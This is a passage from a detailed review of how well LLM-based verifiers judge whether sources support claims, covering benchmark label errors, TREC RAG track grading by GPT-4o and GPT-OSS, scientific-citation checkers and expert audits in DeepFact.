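Seo and colleagues sensibly excluded from their ranking the four models that selected the claims. But OpenAI made o1 as well as two of those four, and similar models are likely to disagree with the same labels. Correcting labels that large models disagree with will tend to raise large models' scores more than MiniCheck's, so MiniCheck's fall in the ranking may partly result from the method.

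The same selection explains why o1 does far worse than guessing on GrayFacts, and worse than Llama 3.1 8B. A claim could enter GrayFacts only if a large model had rejected its label, so other large models should be expected to score low against those labels. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks label ambiguous claims by different rules, which may also be true.

The 276 wrong or ambiguous labels are 16% of the sample, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the full benchmarks. Their filter had already removed many vague claims, which probably lowered the figure. They also balanced the labels, which changed the proportions of labels in most of the datasets. In a separate test on 100 claims from each dataset, the filter kept 94 from REVEAL but only 15 from RAGTruth, so the ClearFacts claims are a poor sample of RAGTruth in particular.

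### Worked examples in the prompt

Earlier comparisons, including the one in *MiniCheck*, usually gave general models an instruction but no examples. Seo and colleagues wrote nine worked examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory", and gave them all to every model. All but one of the general models improved. o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best score in the study, and GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3. With four other sets of nine examples, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4, so the choice of examples made little difference.

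Part of the gain could come from a stricter instruction rather than the examples, because the new prompt also told the model to reject a claim if any information in it was missing from the source. With this prompt, o1 accepted 60% of the GrayFacts claims, down from 86%. Testing the new instruction without the examples would have shown how much each contributed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already the strictest of the general models, seems to be the exception, as its macro-F1 on the LLM-AggreFact part of ClearFacts fell from 88.1 to 86.2.

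Newer models have not clearly beaten o1. *TriQua* (2026), which introduces a way of splitting claims into small facts, tested two Qwen3.5 models on ClearFacts with worked examples. The 397-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 86.2, and the 122-billion-parameter model had 87.6. Splitting the claims first lowered both scores, because a single rejected fact is enough to reject the whole claim.

*TriQua* then examined 50 of the errors that the smaller model made after splitting. The two main causes were overly strict verdicts and flawed or ambiguous labels. So some bad labels remained after the cleaning, and a score in the high 80s may be close to the highest that ClearFacts can measure.

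### How often verifiers disagree with one another

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, took the human labels as given and asked whether verifiers with similar scores behave alike. They ran five verifiers on the 14 datasets in LLM-AggreFact's development split, counting RAGTruth's four parts separately. They then compared the two top scorers, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, by dividing the number of claims both rejected by the number at least one rejected.

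This overlap was below 65% on nine of the 14 datasets and below 50% on five. Overlap can be low even when two verifiers usually agree. If each rejects 20 claims out of 100 and 13 of those are the same, the overlap is 13 out of 27, or 48%, although they give the same verdict on 86 claims. But a developer who reads the rejected claims to find out what a writer gets wrong would see quite different problems depending on the verifier.

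The next table shows false-positive and false-negative rates, in that order.

| Dataset | GPT-4 Turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 71% / 2% | 70% / 6% | 66% / 15% | 93% / 2% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 59% / 4% | 48% / 8% | 37% / 25% | 56% / 13% |
| ClaimVerify | 47% / 7% | 36% / 10% | 26% / 18% | 46% / 10% |
| ExpertQA | 47% / 32% | 33% / 47% | 21% / 65% | 33% / 54% |
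| FactCheck-GPT | 15% / 26% | 9% / 35% | 9% / 40% | 10% / 38% |
| WiCE | 26% / 15% | 14% / 16% | 9% / 57% | 14% / 51% |
| Average of all 14 | 34% / 12% | 31% / 16% | 24% / 29% | 37% / 22% |

On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo and the Bespoke model have nearly the same balanced accuracy, 60.8 and 60.0, but each accepts unsupported claims almost exactly as often as the other rejects supported ones. GPT-4 Turbo's error rates also vary between datasets. It accepts 71% of the unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN and 15% of those in FactCheck-GPT, so its average of 34% is a poor predictor of the rate on new text.

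Wrong labels account for some of these errors. But even if AggreFact-CNN's labels are as unreliable here as in Seo and colleagues' sample, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted every mislabelled or ambiguous summary, it would still have accepted more than a third of the clearly unsupported ones. The Bespoke model, which accepted 31% of unsupported claims here, is almost certainly the MiniCheck 7B that accepted about 15% on ClearFacts. Cleaner labels probably explain part of that difference, but ClearFacts also has a different mix of claims.

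### Estimating how often a writer is wrong

Many researchers use verifiers to estimate what share of a system's claims are unsupported. In TofuEval-MediaSum, annotators found at least one unsupported claim in 49% of one system's summaries. The figure was 19% based on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and 79% based on those of the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck. The two verifiers have almost the same balanced accuracy on that dataset, 68.5 and 68.8.

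Comparisons between systems were more reliable, though not perfect. Godbole and Jia counted a mistake whenever a verifier found a statistically significant difference between two systems that the human labels didn't show, or missed one that they did. On the eight datasets with enough systems to compare, GPT-4 Turbo made this mistake for 26% of pairs and the Bespoke model for 20%. Neither reversed a significant difference.

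If the verifier's error rates are known, the estimate can in principle be corrected. A verifier rejects a share q of the claims, made up of the unsupported claims it catches and the supported ones it wrongly rejects. If u is the true unsupported share, then

q = u(1 − FPR) + (1 − u)FNR, so u = (q − FNR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

The correction divides by the acceptance gap J, so errors in the measured rates matter more when the verifier is weak. Godbole and Jia measured the Bespoke model's error rates on one system's claims in RAGTruth and used them to correct the estimates for five other systems. Averaged over which system was used for calibration, the correction halved the error on one part of RAGTruth and increased it on the other three. Calibrating on the most accurate system gave the worst results, because that system made too few unsupported claims to measure the false-positive rate reliably.

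Moving the threshold worked better. They chose the threshold at which the rejected share matched the unsupported share in one system's human labels, then applied it to the other systems. The average error fell from 14.4 to 3.4 points on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and from 15.4 to 6.0 on the part based on Yelp data. But choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy increased the error on all four parts. Balanced accuracy gives the rare unsupported claims as much total weight as the common supported ones, so the threshold that maximizes it can reject many supported claims to catch a few more unsupported ones.

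### Copied wording and scattered evidence

Godbole and Jia also looked for kinds of text that verifiers misjudge. They measured the share of adjacent word pairs in each claim that also appear in the source. Among the claims with the most copied wording, verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported ones in the summarization and long-answer datasets. Among the claims with the least copied wording, verifiers wrongly rejected many supported ones.

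Verifiers seem to treat shared wording as evidence of support, which favors a writer who copies over one who paraphrases. The correlation alone can't prove this, because a copied sentence with one altered detail is hard for anyone to catch. Godbole and Jia cite stronger evidence from Ramprasad and Wallace, who found that edits to a claim could "game" verifiers without changing the claim's meaning.

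A cleaner test for long sources compared the Bespoke model's verdicts on whole documents with its verdicts on the same documents split into 500-token pieces, which is how smaller verifiers have to read them. Splitting raised the model's average false-negative rate (the share of supported claims it rejected) from 16% to 21% and lowered its false-positive rate from 31% to 28%. The effect was worst on WiCE, where the false-negative rate rose from 16% to 36%. Verdicts changed to "unsupported" mostly when no single piece contained all the wording that the claim shared with the full document.

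## The TREC 2024 RAG Track: human graders and GPT-4o on cited answers

Most of the labels discussed so far come from datasets that different teams built under different rules. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) offers a more uniform test. Each year, research groups submit systems for a shared task, and trained graders from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the conference, mark their output. In 2024 TREC added a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system finds documents and writes an answer that cites them. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared the graders' marks on those citations with marks from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general model of 2024.

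### One sentence, one passage, three grades

The study covers 45 submissions. In 31, the system searched for its own passages, and in the other 14 it wrote from passages the organizers supplied. The 36 topics, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships", came from Bing search logs and call for long answers. The passages came from a collection of 113.5 million pieces of web text, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long.

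Graders read one answer sentence at a time with the first passage it cites, and gave one of three grades:

- Full support means that the passage supports all of the information in the sentence.
- Partial support means that it supports some of the information but not the rest.
- No support means that the passage is completely irrelevant and supports no part of the sentence.

Systems could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, but the track graded each sentence against only one, because grading them all would have left money for fewer topics. As in LLM-AggreFact, a sentence that needs two passages to support it therefore can't be graded as fully supported.

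GPT-4o received the same sentence and passage, with advice to check whether the sentence would be true if it began with "according to the citation", a test close to AIS. It had to answer with only the grade and no reasoning.

For 22 topics, the graders saw only the sentence and the passage. For the other 14, they also saw GPT-4o's grade and could keep or change it.

### Where the grades differed

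When graders worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o gave the same grade to 56% of 6,742 pairs. The next table shows the share of pairs with each combination of grades. Thakur and colleagues give five of the nine shares in their text, and the other four can be calculated from their totals.

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders: full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
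| Graders: partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| Graders: none | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| Total | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

GPT-4o gave a higher grade than the human graders in 31% of pairs and a lower grade in 13%. They differed most on the pairs that the graders marked "no support", which made up 34.7% of the total. GPT-4o marked 60% of those pairs as partial or full support, including 17% as full support.

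Some of these upgrades look right. One answer says that Swift became less naive as she matured, and the cited passage quotes a source as saying "now she's way less naive". The human grader marked the pair "no support", but GPT-4o marked it "partial support".

Given how often the graders and GPT-4o used each grade, they would agree on 34% of the pairs by chance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33. GPT-4o was least reliable when it answered "partial support". Graders agreed with that grade 33% of the time, chose "no support" 42% of the time, and chose "full support" 25% of the time.

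The three grades can be reduced to two verdicts for comparison with the earlier benchmarks. If only full support counts as supported, GPT-4o's false-positive rate is 27% and its false-negative rate is 25%. Its balanced accuracy is 74%, close to what GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored on AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact. GPT-4o's errors are more evenly split between the two types here than on AttributionBench, where most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims. The middle grade may help, because the model can use it for doubtful sentences instead of accepting them.

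If a developer also counted "partial support" as a pass, GPT-4o would accept 60% of the sentences that graders marked "no support" and reject only 7% of the others. Balanced accuracy would fall to 66%. So with GPT-4o, only "full support" is a reasonable pass mark.

### Why the rankings agree when single grades don't

Thakur and colleagues also scored each system as a whole, giving a sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Weighted precision averages these points over sentences with a citation, while weighted recall averages them over all sentences and counts those without a citation as 0.

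Suppose an answer about the Harlow Bridge has three sentences. The first gives the date and the cost and cites the local history page, which confirms only the date, so it scores 0.5. The second gives only the date and cites the same page, so it scores 1. The third has no citation. Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75, and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.5.

GPT-4o's scores and the graders' scores ranked the systems similarly. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was above 0.79 for both measures, whether or not graders saw GPT-4o's grades. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.79 means that the rankings agree on about nine pairs in ten.

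This can happen despite 56% agreement on single grades because a system's score averages many sentences, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. A tendency to give high grades doesn't cancel out, but it preserves the ranking if it raises every system's score by about the same amount. On the topics that graders marked from scratch, GPT-4o gave all 45 systems higher weighted precision than the graders did. The average difference was 11 points, leaving out one system whose two scores seem to cover different amounts of text. Its published figures list fewer than two sentences per answer for the graders and 14 for GPT-4o. The graders' scores ranged from below 0.2 to 0.79, so most pairs of systems were far enough apart to keep their order despite GPT-4o's higher scores.

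GPT-4o also preserved the gaps between systems better than the table of grades would suggest. On average, it gave 0.39 to sentences that graders gave 0, and 0.85 to sentences that graders gave 1. If those averages held for every system, a system that graders scored 0.17 would get about 0.47 from GPT-4o. But GPT-4o gave only 0.24 to a North Carolina State University submission that graders scored 0.17.

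Two things could explain why GPT-4o was so much stricter with that system than the averages imply. Weak systems probably cite many passages that are plainly off topic, which GPT-4o rejects as readily as a person does. Some of the graders' "no support" grades are also mistakes in which they overlooked real support, and graders have few chances to make that mistake when a system's citations are mostly bad.

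But the amount GPT-4o added varied from 1 to 19 points across the 44 systems in the 11-point average, enough to reverse some sizeable differences between systems. The graders scored the system *ginger_top_5* ten points above *ICL-mistral*, 0.37 to 0.27, while GPT-4o scored *ICL-mistral* higher, 0.45 to 0.42.

Scores for one system on one topic varied much more, since answers averaged only about eight sentences. GPT-4o's grades are therefore fairly good evidence about which of two systems cites better over 22 topics, but much weaker evidence about a single answer, and weaker still about a single sentence.

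### What changed when graders saw GPT-4o's grade

On the 14 topics where graders could see GPT-4o's grade, agreement rose to 72% (of 4,165 pairs) and kappa to about 0.57. The next table shows how often the graders agreed with each of GPT-4o's grades.

| GPT-4o's grade | Graders agreed, from scratch | Graders agreed, grade shown |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
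| No support | 76% | 84% |

Agreement rose most for partial support, where the graders' own judgment was probably least certain. Graders and GPT-4o were one grade apart on 37% of pairs when graders worked from scratch, but on only 20% when they saw GPT-4o's grade. They were two grades apart ("full" versus "none") on about 7% of pairs in both cases. Seeing the grade seems to have led graders to adopt it in close calls, without changing the number of two-grade disagreements.

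The higher agreement could come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. It could also mean that GPT-4o's grade was useful. A grader who was about to write "no support" might see "partial support", read the passage again and find the relevant line. The study can't separate these explanations because no pair was graded both with and without GPT-4o's grade visible.

Some of the 16-point rise could also come from easier topics, since the topics differed between the two conditions. GPT-4o's mix of grades was slightly different on the 14 topics, but that explains only about one point of the rise. Other differences in difficulty are harder to rule out.

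Whatever the cause, the 72% shouldn't count as a measure of GPT-4o's accuracy, because the human graders were correcting GPT-4o's own labels. The 56% is the better figure. The same caution applies to any dataset whose annotators corrected a model's labels instead of writing their own.

### A second person reads 537 disagreements

To find out which grades were right when they differed, Thakur and colleagues drew about 15 disagreements at random from each topic, 537 in all. One person who had not taken part in the original grading graded them from scratch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model also graded them, using the same prompt as GPT-4o.

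| | Second person agreed with GPT-4o | Second person agreed with the NIST grader | Second person agreed with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally graded from scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Originally graded with GPT-4o's grade shown | 52% | 37% | 11% |

The second person sided with GPT-4o more often in both cases. The bottom row is more surprising because those graders had seen GPT-4o's grade and chosen to overrule it, yet the second person agreed with them on only 37% of the pairs.

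Thakur and colleagues found that human graders sometimes missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, a grader marked "no support" for the claim that Taylor Swift and the singer Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage says so. Graders also sometimes gave full support when the passage offered none, perhaps because they already knew the topic. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as ignoring the end of a long sentence.

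Not all of these verdicts are convincing. One answer says that "some partners" reportedly took advantage of Swift's naivety. Thakur and colleagues count the human grader's "full support" as correct and GPT-4o's "partial support" as an error. But the part of the passage they quote mentions only one partner, John Mayer, so GPT-4o's stricter grade is defensible.

For pairs originally graded from scratch, the second person's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the NIST grader. These values are low partly because the sample contains only pairs on which GPT-4o and the grader disagreed, so anyone who agrees with one must disagree with the other. They therefore can't be compared with a kappa from an ordinary sample, such as the 0.33 between GPT-4o and the graders.

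The sample also leaves out the 56% of pairs where GPT-4o and the grader agreed. If the second person had confirmed 80% of those grades (an invented figure), they would have agreed with GPT-4o on about 67% of all the pairs that graders marked from scratch, and with the grader on about 58%. The 9-point gap doesn't depend on the 80%, because the pairs outside the sample add the same amount to both figures.

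The 58% is close to the 56% agreement between GPT-4o and the graders, so GPT-4o may agree with a NIST grader about as often as another person would. This is only a rough estimate. Measuring it directly would require two graders to mark the same pairs, which the study didn't include.

There was also only one second person, whose standard may have been unusual. They gave full support to half of the 537 pairs. GPT-4o had given it to a little over a third of such disagreements, and the NIST graders to about a quarter. The second person was therefore more lenient than GPT-4o, which had itself looked too lenient compared with the graders. Either the graders overlooked a lot of support, or the second person accepted looser matches between sentence and passage. Thakur and colleagues don't report which grades the second person changed, so their results can't be used to correct the 60% and 17% figures,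 which are probably too high by an unknown amount.

Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more than either human grader did, with a kappa of 0.60 on the pairs graded from scratch. Thakur and colleagues take this as further support for GPT-4o, but the two models may share the same tendencies, since each labeled about half of the 537 pairs as partial support. A second model with the same prompt is therefore a poor substitute for a second human grader.

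The re-grading is good evidence that many of GPT-4o's disagreements with people are not errors by GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence for the paper's suggestion that models can replace human graders, because the second human grader rejected GPT-4o's grade on about half of the disputed pairs.

### The 2025 track and a newer judge

The 2025 track used requests of two or three sentences instead of short queries. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report support grades for 17 of these requests in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. The track kept the three grades and still checked only the first citation, but the judge was now GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

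GPT-OSS also gave nearly every submission a higher weighted precision than the graders did, by about 14 points on average, compared with 11 for GPT-4o in 2024. The requests and the systems had changed as well as the judge, so the larger gap doesn't show that GPT-OSS is more lenient than GPT-4o.

Upadhyay and colleagues call GPT-OSS a reliable surrogate for manual evaluation when the aim is to score whole systems. The published scores give a Kendall's τ of about 0.8 for weighted precision, so GPT-OSS and the graders again ordered about nine in ten pairs of systems the same way. The disagreements can be large. Graders scored one system 0.49 and another 0.57, while GPT-OSS scored them 0.80 and 0.63, reversing their order.

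The overview doesn't report how often GPT-OSS and the graders agreed on individual sentences. In 2024, τ was near 0.8 with 56% agreement, so the 2025 ranking is little evidence of whether the newer judge is better at individual verdicts.

The 2025 results also show that a support score is a poor measure of how useful an answer is. The submission with the highest weighted precision from the graders, 0.84, covered 16% of the subtopics in the requests, which graders found to be the lowest coverage among 20 submissions. The submission with the highest coverage, 70%, had a weighted precision of 0.36.

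### Judges that come from the same family as the writers

Many systems in these tracks use large language models to write their answers, and Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auto-Judge* that a judge may favor text from its own model family. The 2024 scores allow a rough check because four submissions have names that suggest GPT-4o wrote the answers. On the topics graded from scratch, GPT-4o scored these submissions 9 to 12 points higher than the human graders did, close to the average gap of 11 points. The scores show no sign of a large bias, but four systems are too few to rule out a small one.

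*Auto-Judge*, a benchmark for comparing automatic judges on answers from several TREC tracks, has one test of citation support, which doesn't involve human grades. Farzi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B check whether cited documents support each sentence, and compared the resulting ranking of systems with the official one, which came from an automatic evaluator running Llama 3.3 70B. Kendall's τ between the rankings was only 0.47 for sentence support, although the two models are closely related and used the same prompt. Farzi and colleagues attribute the difference to the model version and to different ways of combining the verdicts for each sentence.

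That τ isn't directly comparable with the 0.79 from 2024, because rankings are harder to reproduce when systems have similar scores. But it shows that the ranking can depend on details of the setup as well as on the judge. Farzi and colleagues built the benchmark for a 2026 TREC track on automatic judges, which could supply new human grades. So far, no published study seems to compare NIST support grades sentence by sentence with those of any judge newer than GPT-4o.

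## Verifiers on scientific claims and on reports by research agents

The TREC graders compared one sentence with one short web passage. Research agents, systems that search for and read many documents before they write, produce text that is harder to check. The evidence for a sentence may be deep in a long paper or spread across several papers, and it can take a specialist to notice that the sentence overstates it. In a pilot for *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), annotators who worked on reinforcement learning for language models were often slower and made more mistakes when the report was about retrieval-augmented generation, a neighboring specialty.

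### Five verifiers on 208 scientific claims

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested five verifiers on 208 claim-abstract pairs from SciFact, a dataset in which people checked scientific claims against paper abstracts. The abstract supports the claim in 137 pairs and contradicts it in the other 71. The test therefore measures how well verifiers catch contradictions rather than claims that merely lack evidence. GPT-4 was bad at catching contradictions in Yue and colleagues' 2023 study.

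AttrScore-3B is a three-billion-parameter checker from that 2023 study. The OpenScholar judge comes from a system that answers questions using scientific papers. RAGAS is a toolkit for scoring answers written from retrieved documents.

| Verifier | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 46% | 10% | 71.7 | 0.46 |
| OpenScholar judge | 8% | 50% | 70.6 | 0.34 |
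| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% | 68.8 | 0.31 |
| RAGAS | 4% | 70% | 62.9 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 3% | 75% | 61.0 | 0.16 |

AttrScore-3B accepted 33 of the 71 contradicted SciFact claims. GPT-4o accepted only 6 but rejected more than half of the supported claims, the reverse of its behavior on AttributionBench. This may be because matching a SciFact claim to an abstract often takes some inference, but the prompts also differ.

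The verifiers' scores in the table differ mostly because each verifier uses a different threshold for judging a claim supported. ROC AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was 0.88 for AttrScore-3B, 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for the DeBERTa model, which has the lowest kappa of the five verifiers. Goo and colleagues therefore chose AttrScore-3B because it is cheap to run.

Goo and colleagues also compared two prompts for their verifier, but their paper is inconsistent about how. According to the main text, they used a separate set of 802 SciFact pairs to select the prompt, while the supplement describes that set as the held-out test. On those pairs, the prompt they kept accepted 52% of the unsupported claims and rejected 6% of the supported ones. The other prompt separated the two groups better, accepting 28% and rejecting 13%. They preferred the first because they consider losing a genuine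 citation worse than an extra review. But their system only marks doubtful citations for review, so a wrong flag adds some reading time without removing the citation.

They then ran verifiers on answers that four open models had written in the style of OpenScholar and PaperQA2, another literature agent. Depending on the verifier, about 3% to about 18% of citations were judged unsupported. The published shares imply that, in a sample of 300 cited sentences, AttrScore-3B flagged 13 as unsupported, GPT-4o 20 and the DeBERTa model 53. AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o both flagged only 5 of the same sentences.

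Goo and colleagues attribute much of the higher rates to strict verifiers rejecting good citations. That is probably right, but the SciFact error rates can't be used to estimate how much this contributes. If the DeBERTa model had rejected 75% of the supported citations here, as it did on SciFact, it would have flagged most of the 300.

### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

To control how many unsupported citations get through, Goo and colleagues use split conformal calibration, a method that turns labelled examples into a guarantee about new ones. Suppose a team has 25 citations that people labelled unsupported and wants to catch 90% of new unsupported citations:

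1. The verifier scores the 25 citations, and the team sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
2. The team multiplies 26, one more than the number of examples, by 0.9 and rounds the result, 23.4, up to 24.
3. The 24th-lowest score becomes the threshold, and the team flags every new citation that scores at or below it.

If a new unsupported citation is the same kind of case as the 25, its score is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 24 in 26 (92%) chance of falling at or below the threshold. In the researchers' test with 25 examples, this rule caught 92% of unsupported citations, while using the 90th percentile of the scores as the threshold caught 85%. With about 200 examples, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

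The guarantee depends on the new citations resembling the labelled ones, and here they did not. Goo and colleagues calibrated on QASA, a set of questions about research papers, where the unsupported examples pair an answer with an irrelevant passage from the same paper. AttrScore-3B gave these an average score of 0.20, but gave the contradicted SciFact claims 0.50. The threshold that caught 90% of the unsupported QASA examples caught only 37% of the contradicted SciFact claims, so a verifier set to a 10% false-positive rate would have had a 63% rate on SciFact.

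A threshold of 0.83 would catch 90% of the contradicted SciFact claims, but it would also flag about 46% of the citations in the agents' answers. Supported SciFact claims average 0.83, so many good citations would score below the threshold. Goo and colleagues advise labelling at least 200 citations from one's own system before setting a threshold. Mistaken citations in practice are probably easier to catch than the contradictions in SciFact and harder to catch than the QASA examples.

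### What happens to a flagged citation

The system keeps flagged sentences and looks for other passages to support them. For each one, it uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by shared words, to pick the most similar of the other passages the agent had retrieved. The verifier then checks that passage. If the passage supports the sentence, the system moves the citation to it. Otherwise, the system marks the citation as unverified, for a person to review.

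In one example, an agent wrote that certain attacks reveal leaks of sensitive information, and cited a passage that says only that developers train word embeddings on sensitive data. BM25 found another passage about how models leak information, and the system moved the citation there. On QASA, BM25 ranked the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice. But Goo and colleagues found that for most of the flagged claims in the agents' answers, there was no supporting passage to cite instead.

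The repair step also gives a false claim another chance to be accepted. BM25 favors passages that share the claim's vocabulary, and a passage that contradicts a claim shares about as many words with it as one that supports it. The recheck has to distinguish the two, but AttrScore-3B accepted nearly half of the contradicted claims in SciFact.

### Experts working alone and with an agent

DeepFact covers deep research reports, which are long reports that agents write on research questions. Many sentences in them have no citation or combine several sources, so Huang and colleagues ask whether the scientific literature as a whole supports each sentence, rather than whether the cited page does. For example, one SciFact abstract reports that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events. The claim is attributable to the abstract under the AIS standard, but DeepFact's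 verifier rejected it because newer studies with longer follow-up had found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health. Each wrote six research questions in an area where they had published as first author, then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. Their full pay depended on passing a hidden test of 143 claims whose answers the researchers knew. The researchers had made 120 false by altering real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were narrow facts that their cited sources clearly support.

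Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. Marking every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims were false. Only 23 claims were supported, so at least 33 of the experts' 56 mistakes were acceptances of false claims. Their false-positive rate was therefore between 28% and 47%, no better than that of many verifiers in this field.

The experts then audited their verdicts in three rounds. In each round, they compared them with those of an agent that had searched the literature and explained its reasoning, and changed a verdict if the agent's evidence was stronger.

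| Stage | Correct on the 143 hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| After auditing SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| After auditing DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| After auditing DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

In the first round, the agent was right on 40 of the 56 claims that the experts had got wrong, and the experts adopted its answer on 32 of those 40. The agent was wrong on 23 claims that the experts had got right, and it misled them on 4 of those. In the TREC study, it was unclear whether graders who saw GPT-4o's grade were drawn toward it or helped by it. In this study the correct answers were known, and most of the changes were corrections. But auditing never helped when the expert and the agent were both wrong.

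Some of the gain may not come from the agents' evidence. The experts saw the same claims four times, and a second look without an agent might also have raised their score. Because five in six claims were false, an agent that pushed the experts to reject more claims would also have improved their accuracy, even with weak arguments. Such a push can't explain all of the improvement, since the experts' final accuracy of 90.9% is above the 84% they would have scored by rejecting every claim.

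### DeepFact's verifier against earlier checkers

DeepFact-Eval, the verifier from the last two rounds, reads the whole report for context, writes several search queries and summarizes the documents it finds. It then uses detailed questions to check each document for information the summary may have missed. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more before giving a verdict.

The next table shows results on 621 claims from 15 reports, including the hidden ones. The error rates are approximations calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

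| Checker | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 87.2% | 20% | 8% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 83.4% | 25% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1), ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 44% | 11% |
| GPT-Researcher, an open research agent | 69.1% | 78% | 1% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 41% | 42% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 20% | 59% |

FIRE and SAFE are earlier fact-checkers that judge claims from search results. Huang and colleagues report leads of 14.3 points over the best research agent and 24.9 over the best of the earlier fact-checkers. About 61% of the claims are supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would be more accurate than FIRE and SAFE. GPT-Researcher comes close to accepting every claim. Its acceptance gap J is about 0.21, the same as SAFE's, and it is more accurate than SAFE mainly because most of the claims are supported.

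DeepFact-Eval had an advantage over the other verifiers because it supplied the arguments in the last two audit rounds, which led the experts to revise some labels to match its verdicts. The researchers then scored it against those labels. The known-answer claims reduce this advantage but don't remove it, because they make up less than a quarter of the test. DeepFact-Eval's 14-point lead is probably too large to be due to this advantage alone.

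The verifier is also expensive. With GPT-4.1 it costs about $1.16 per claim, or 21 cents when it checks ten related claims together. Checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350 at the higher rate.

### What an imperfect yardstick does to the scores

If human labels are right a fraction *a* of the time, a verifier is right a fraction *v* of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the two will agree on a fraction

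*av* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*)

of two-way verdicts. With labels as accurate as the experts' first attempt, a perfect verifier would score 60.8%. A verifier that is right 90% of the time would score 58.6%, and one that is right 60% of the time would score 52.2%. A real difference of 30 points would look like 6. With labels that are 90.9% accurate, the same difference would look like about 25.

The 60.8% figure shows that expertise and good pay don't guarantee accurate labels. It doesn't apply to the earlier benchmarks, because comparing a sentence with one passage is much easier than checking it against a whole literature, and because most of the hidden claims were designed to deceive. Agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since they can share a mistake. Hidden claims with known answers measure label accuracy directly, but few of the benchmarks covered so far included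 any.

Huang and colleagues also examined claims in older datasets where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the label. It disagreed on 29 of 188 SciFact claims, and in 12 of those the abstract did not justify the label. For example, the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" is labeled as supported. The abstract reports no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also reports uncertain evidence that carriers of one rare variant had about twice the odds of the disease. Goo and colleagues also used SciFact labels, so some of their verifiers' apparent errors are probably label errors.

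DeepFact-Eval also disagreed with 90 of 200 labels from ExpertQA, the dataset on which almost every verifier scores near 60. Experts relabelled 30 of these 90 claims without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. This makes careless labelling a likelier explanation for those scores, but it isn't a direct test, because these labels record whether a sentence is true, while the ExpertQA scores in AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact depend on whether a source supports it. Nobody relabelled the claims on which DeepFact-Eval and the dataset agreed.

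### Verifiers against doctors

In medicine, an LLM verifier has matched doctors, at least by overall agreement, at judging whether cited sources support a statement. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) describes a verifier that checks whether web sources support chatbots' medical statements. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, it agreed with the doctors' consensus 88.0% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average. Wu, Wu and colleagues published the study in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

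The comparison slightly favors the verifier, because a consensus evens out individual doctors' mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single colleague. The preprint also found no statistically significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the verifier and the doctors are equally good, since with 284 pairs the margin of error is about four points either way.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) gives both error rates. GPT-4o answered medical questions, split each answer into single facts, and marked each fact true or false after retrieving seven passages from clinical guidelines. Medical experts then judged whether its verdicts were right. The paper counts a fact marked false as a positive, so the table converts its figures.

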